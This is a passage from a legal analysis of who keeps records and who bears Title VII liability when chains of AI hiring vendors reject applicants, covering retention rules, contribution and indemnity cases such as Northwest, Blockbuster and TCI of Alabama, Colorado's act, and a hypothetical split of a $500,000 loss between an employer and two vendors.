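These records can help an applicant only if the companies still have them when she asks. U.S. federal regulations under Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act require employers to keep hiring records for at least one year. Once someone files a discrimination charge under Title VII, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. California requires employers to keep hiring records for four years, and since October 2025 its rule has expressly covered data that automated decision systems use or produce. In the European Union, the AI Act will require vendors and employers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

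The federal rule applies to records an employer has "made or kept", so it doesn't require anyone to create the entries in the table above. It is also written for employers, so a vendor would probably share the duty only if courts extended Judge Lin's reading of "employer" to record-keeping. California's regulations already treat an employer's agents as employers, so B is more likely to have to keep its own data for the four years there.

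One year is short compared with the time some applicants have to sue. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives them two years from discovering a violation, but no more than five years from the violation itself. An applicant who learns in the third year that B attached a stranger's profile to her could still sue, but an employer that kept records only for the federal minimum would have deleted the evidence long before.

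But a log that could explain every rejection would also hold a great deal about people who didn't get the job, including saved copies of their public profiles, guesses about their interest in the work, and perhaps a model's speculation about whether a career gap was due to illness. It would also contain the profile of the other woman, who never applied. To calculate selection rates, the employer also needs applicants' sex, race and age, which it should store apart from anything the agents or the recruiter can read. A break-in at any one company would expose the part of the log it holds. European law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so an employer there would have to justify each field and set a date for deleting it.

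*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This does little to reduce record-keeping in hiring, because rejection is the high-risk action and up to 917 of the 1,000 applicants are rejected.

Splitting the storage would do more. Each vendor could keep its own detailed record, while the employer kept only the result, the reference number and a signed fingerprint of the vendor's record. If an applicant disputed her score, B would hand over her record and the employer could check that nobody had rewritten it. Fewer companies would then hold copies of her data. The fingerprint should cover the whole record, because anyone could work out a score from a fingerprint of the score alone. If B scores in half points from 0 to 5, there are only eleven possible fingerprints, so anyone could compute them all and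 find the match.

The arrangement works only if B keeps the original for as long as applicants can sue. B would have to store a stranger's profile, which it should never have attached, for five years. That is a long time, but without the profile nobody could show where the 2.5 came from.

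## Can contracts shift the responsibility?

The companies in a delegation chain can agree by contract who keeps the records, who checks the tools and who pays if an applicant sues. The applicant signs none of these contracts, so they don't limit whom she can sue or what she can claim. They also don't release the employer from its own duties, such as the notices it owes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The contracts affect the applicant mainly by determining what evidence survives and whether the company that made the mistake pays for it.

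### What the companies can promise each other

A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true. Vendor B could warrant that it uses no outside data, or that an independent auditor tested its software within the past year. If the promise is false, the other company can claim damages for breach of contract. But a warranty covers only what someone thought to ask about. If each vendor in the invented case warranted only its own impact ratio, the employer would have no promise about the whole chain.

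The employer can also require a vendor to cooperate with audits and hand over data. It needs to do this in advance, because a company may have no other right to the records, as the dispute over customer data in *Mobley* showed. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's act will require vendors to tell employers about significant updates and to keep compliance records, such as version numbers, change logs and update notices, for three years. The act doesn't mention an applicant's score or the profile behind it, so the employer would be wise to put both in the contract.

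Two further clauses deal with money. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one company can claim from the other. Chang writes that Workday negotiates indemnities with its more than ten thousand customers, but doesn't set out the terms. Lawsuits have made public some older contracts between employers and staffing firms, which supply candidates much as hiring vendors do:

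- Venturi Staffing Partners, which supplied temporary workers to the video rental chain Blockbuster, promised to cover any loss from an employment claim that treated Blockbuster as the employer.
- Three staffing firms promised the recycling company TCI of Alabama that they would refer workers lawfully, and that they would cover claims caused by their own breach of contract.

Both employers later asked a court to enforce these promises in a discrimination case, and both failed.

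Even with an indemnity that a court will enforce, the protected company is still the defendant, as the research firm Staffing Industry Analysts points out. It suffers the bad publicity, usually doesn't control the litigation, and may have to pay its own costs if it has to sue to enforce the indemnity.

### Employers can't pass on a Title VII judgment

Judges distinguish indemnification, which moves the whole loss from one wrongdoer to another, from contribution, which makes each wrongdoer pay its share. The Supreme Court refused employers a right to contribution in 1981.

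For decades, Northwest Airlines paid its male cabin attendants more than its female ones, under wage agreements it negotiated with the attendants' unions. The women sued only the airline and said they didn't hold one of the unions responsible. They won, and the airline, which said it owed about $37 million, then sued the unions to make them pay a share.

In *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Transport Workers Union of America, AFL-CIO* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the airline could not make its unions share the cost of its liability under Title VII and the Equal Pay Act. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the unions were partly to blame, that the female employees could have sued them, that it was unfair for the airline to pay alone, and that good policy favoured sharing the cost. But Congress had written both laws to regulate employers for the benefit of employees, and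 had given employers no right to contribution. The Court held that federal judges could not add one to so detailed a scheme.

Before this ruling, most lower courts that had considered the question under Title VII had allowed contribution. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit did so in 1980, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside a week after deciding *Northwest*. In a single case, the EEOC told the appeals court that contribution would serve Title VII's purpose and then told the Supreme Court that it would undermine that purpose.

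The airline had no contract that promised it a share of the money, so *Northwest* didn't settle whether companies can create such a right by contract. Judge Roger Titus of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland considered that question in *EEOC v. Blockbuster Inc*, decided in January 2010. The EEOC accused Blockbuster of tolerating the harassment of women and Hispanic workers at a warehouse. Venturi had subcontracted its work there to a third company, Express Personnel, whose office manager received and investigated the workers' complaints. Blockbuster argued that it wanted Venturi to pay only for what Express had done wrong.

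Titus rejected Blockbuster's indemnity claim, holding that an employer would defeat Title VII's main goal if it could "contract around its obligations" and shift all responsibility to someone else. Blockbuster also tried to present the claim as one for contribution or breach of contract. Titus found that the breach claim was still a claim for indemnity, because the contract promised nothing else. He added that Blockbuster could be liable only for its own violations, so there was no shared loss to divide through contribution.

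The most recent ruling is *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. TCI of Alabama, LLC*, which Judge Corey Maze of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama issued on 9 March 2026. The EEOC alleged that TCI had refused to hire women as labourers, partly because they would "distract" the men, and had told its staffing firms not to refer any. TCI replied that if this was true, the firms had broken the law by obeying, and had therefore breached their contracts and owed TCI its damages and legal fees.

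Maze held that Title VII preempts the claim, meaning the federal statute overrides the right TCI would otherwise have under its contracts. He found the case against indemnity even stronger than in *Blockbuster*, because TCI could otherwise tell others to help it break the law and then collect from them when the government caught it. Four months later, a judge approved a $2.6 million settlement between TCI and the EEOC (Elletson 2026, *Recycling Co. Strikes $2.6M Deal In EEOC Sex Bias Suit*).

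The closest precedent in TCI's favor was *Haynes v. Ocean Hospitalities* (2013), in which a federal court in Florida let two joint employers seek indemnity from each other under a contract. That case concerned wages and hours, and neither company was accused of telling the other to break the law. Maze wrote that none of TCI's cases combined Title VII with an instruction to break the law. An employer that gave no such instruction and knew nothing of the bias may therefore still be able to seek indemnity, and that situation is more likely when a vendor's software causes a disparate impact. Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree.

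An employer in that position would still have to answer Titus's argument. If a vendor always covered the loss, the employer would have little reason to ask how the vendor's software treats women. The employer could reply that making the vendor pay would reduce discrimination more, because the vendor is the one that can fix the software. But the Supreme Court accepted a similar policy argument in *Northwest* and still ruled against the airline.

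Neither judge protected the staffing firms from claims by applicants or the government. In a footnote, Maze wrote that the firms might be liable under Title VII in another case, and the EEOC had already brought such a case. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Sues Staffing Company in Alabama for Sex-Based Hiring Bias* (2025) reports that the agency sued WorkSmart, one of the three firms, for failing to hire or refer qualified women to TCI over a three-year period.

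That suit began with a charge by an EEOC commissioner rather than an applicant's complaint, according to Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Sues Staffing Firm Over Client's Alleged Male-Only Hiring Request*. The law firm also says Title VII forbids staffing firms from complying with a client's discriminatory preference. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose agent followed an instruction to skip women could not use that instruction as a defence.

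### Colorado's limits on indemnity

Colorado's act voids any contract term that protects a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in a violation of the state's discrimination law. The ban covers promises to defend the company, promises to pay, and any other term that has the same effect. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises companies to look for such terms in their vendor contracts before the act takes effect.

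A vendor can still rely on an indemnity if it supplied the documents the act requires and the employer used its tool in a way the vendor never intended, advertised or agreed to. Companies can also insure themselves against these claims.

The act voids only protection for a company's own acts, so the ban appears to allow a clause under which Vendor B covers losses that B's own mistakes cause the employer. Such a clause would have little to cover, because a Colorado court divides fault between the companies and the employer should pay only for its own share. The clause would matter mostly for legal costs, or where existing state law lets an applicant collect the full amount from one company.

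### Vendor B's mistake, Vendor A's contract

Suppose the employer hires Vendor A to do all the screening, and A buys the scores from Vendor B. B's software gives women lower scores, and neither A nor the employer notices. The rejected women sue under Title VII, and the employer has to pay them $500,000.

A had promised to indemnify the employer for anything its subcontractors did. B had promised A that its scores were free of unlawful bias, but had capped its liability at the fees A paid, which came to $1,480 ($2 for each of 740 applicants). The employer has no contract with B.

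| Rule | Employer pays | Vendor A pays | Vendor B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law, if the court follows *Blockbuster* | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Federal law, if a court enforced both contracts | $0 | $498,520 | $1,480 |
| Colorado discrimination law, if the women sue all three and the court puts 10% of the fault on the employer, 20% on A and 70% on B | $50,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |

The first row follows closely from *Blockbuster*, which also involved an employer, its contractor and a subcontractor. The employer can't enforce A's indemnity, can't claim contribution from either vendor because of *Northwest*, and can't sue B for breach of contract because the two have no contract. It might still recover the fees it paid A for defective work, since that would not shift Title VII liability, but the fees would be a tiny part of the loss.

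If courts enforced the contracts, A would bear almost all of the loss, although it made none of the scoring mistakes. A could have protected itself by refusing the cap or by testing B's scores before passing them on. Under federal law, B pays a large amount only if the women sue it directly, which requires them to know that it exists and persuade a court that it was the employer's legal agent. The cap wouldn't protect B from their claims, because it only limits what A can claim.

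If the employer's own coordinating agent had found B through an Agent Card, the employer might have a contract with B after all. But B would have written the terms, and the agent would have accepted them within seconds unless the employer had set minimum terms on warranties, data access and the cap.

### Where should the responsibility rest?

Some of these results look unfair, but courts and legislators disagree about what should replace them. One option is to hold the employer alone responsible. The applicant knows the employer's name, so she wouldn't have to work out which company's software rejected her. The employer also decides whether to use a chain of agents, and it is best placed to test the whole chain for bias.

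This option gives B little reason to improve. B risks losing the customer, but if the customer's software picked B for a single batch of scores, the customer may never learn that B was the problem, and the software may pick B again. Other employers would keep buying the same biased scores. An employer may also be too small for Title VII to cover, or unable to pay. Blockbuster agreed to pay more than $2 million to settle the harassment case, but it filed for bankruptcy while the case was pending and later closed its former business, according to The National Law Review's *EEOC Said Retailer Created Hostile Environment for Female and Hispanic Workers*.

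Chang would also hold a vendor liable if it has the power to decide. That works well when one company's software screens applicants for thousands of employers, because a lawsuit against that company can fix the problem for all of them. In a chain, the power to decide is divided, so each vendor can plausibly say that another company made the decision. If the law held only vendors responsible, nobody might be liable for a disparity that builds up across the whole chain. Releasing the employer would therefore be a mistake, and Chang doesn't propose it.

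Software companies object that liability of this kind would paralyse their industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies and recruiters have been liable as legal agents for decades and have not collapsed. Chang adds that the test does not cover companies that only supply a tool, and that vendors and employers can reallocate the risk by contract.

The comparison with staffing agencies is reasonable but incomplete. One of the decisions Chang cites to support it, *Spirt*, concerned retirement benefits. A recruiter who earns thousands of dollars for each hire can also afford a lawsuit more easily than a company that earns $2 for each score. The second answer is stronger because it would exclude many of the businesses the objection is about.

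Chang's answer about contracts is the weakest. It relies on indemnity to "handle the rest", but the courts in *TCI* and *Blockbuster* held that companies can't use indemnity to move Title VII liability. If other courts agree, a vendor that is directly liable may be unable to recover from an employer that misused its product, just as the employer can't recover from the vendor. Both could still buy insurance, but insurance spreads the cost without putting it on the company at fault. The objection is therefore stronger than Chang allows, though it supports letting companies share the loss, not exempting vendors.

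A third possibility is joint and several liability, under which the applicant can collect the full amount from any responsible company and the companies divide the cost among themselves. This helps an applicant who can identify only one company in the chain, but it is fair to the companies only if the one that pays can recover from the others. In *Northwest*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the arguments for such a right, including that it is inequitable to make one wrongdoer pay for everything and sensible to deter them all, but held that only Congress could create it.

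Colorado instead told courts to divide the fault, without creating any new joint and several liability. Each company then pays for its share, but the applicant bears the risk that one of them can't pay. If a court awards her $100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on B, a start-up that has since closed, she may receive only $30,000. Dividing the fault also requires evidence of what each agent did, and the vendors hold most of it.

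For a chain, the best rule would probably combine parts of all three. The employer would owe the applicant the full amount, so she could claim it all from one company, but she could also sue any vendor for its own part in the decision. Whichever company paid could then recover from the others according to their fault. If B had closed, the loss would fall on the employer, whose process included B. Because the right to recover would come from a statute, the $1,480 cap in B's contract with A would not protect B from the employer.

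Congress would have to enact a right to contribution for Title VII claims. This right would also answer part of the software companies' objection. Under present federal law, if women won against B alone, B could have to pay the whole $500,000, even if A had ignored obvious warnings about the scores. With the right, B could make A pay its share.
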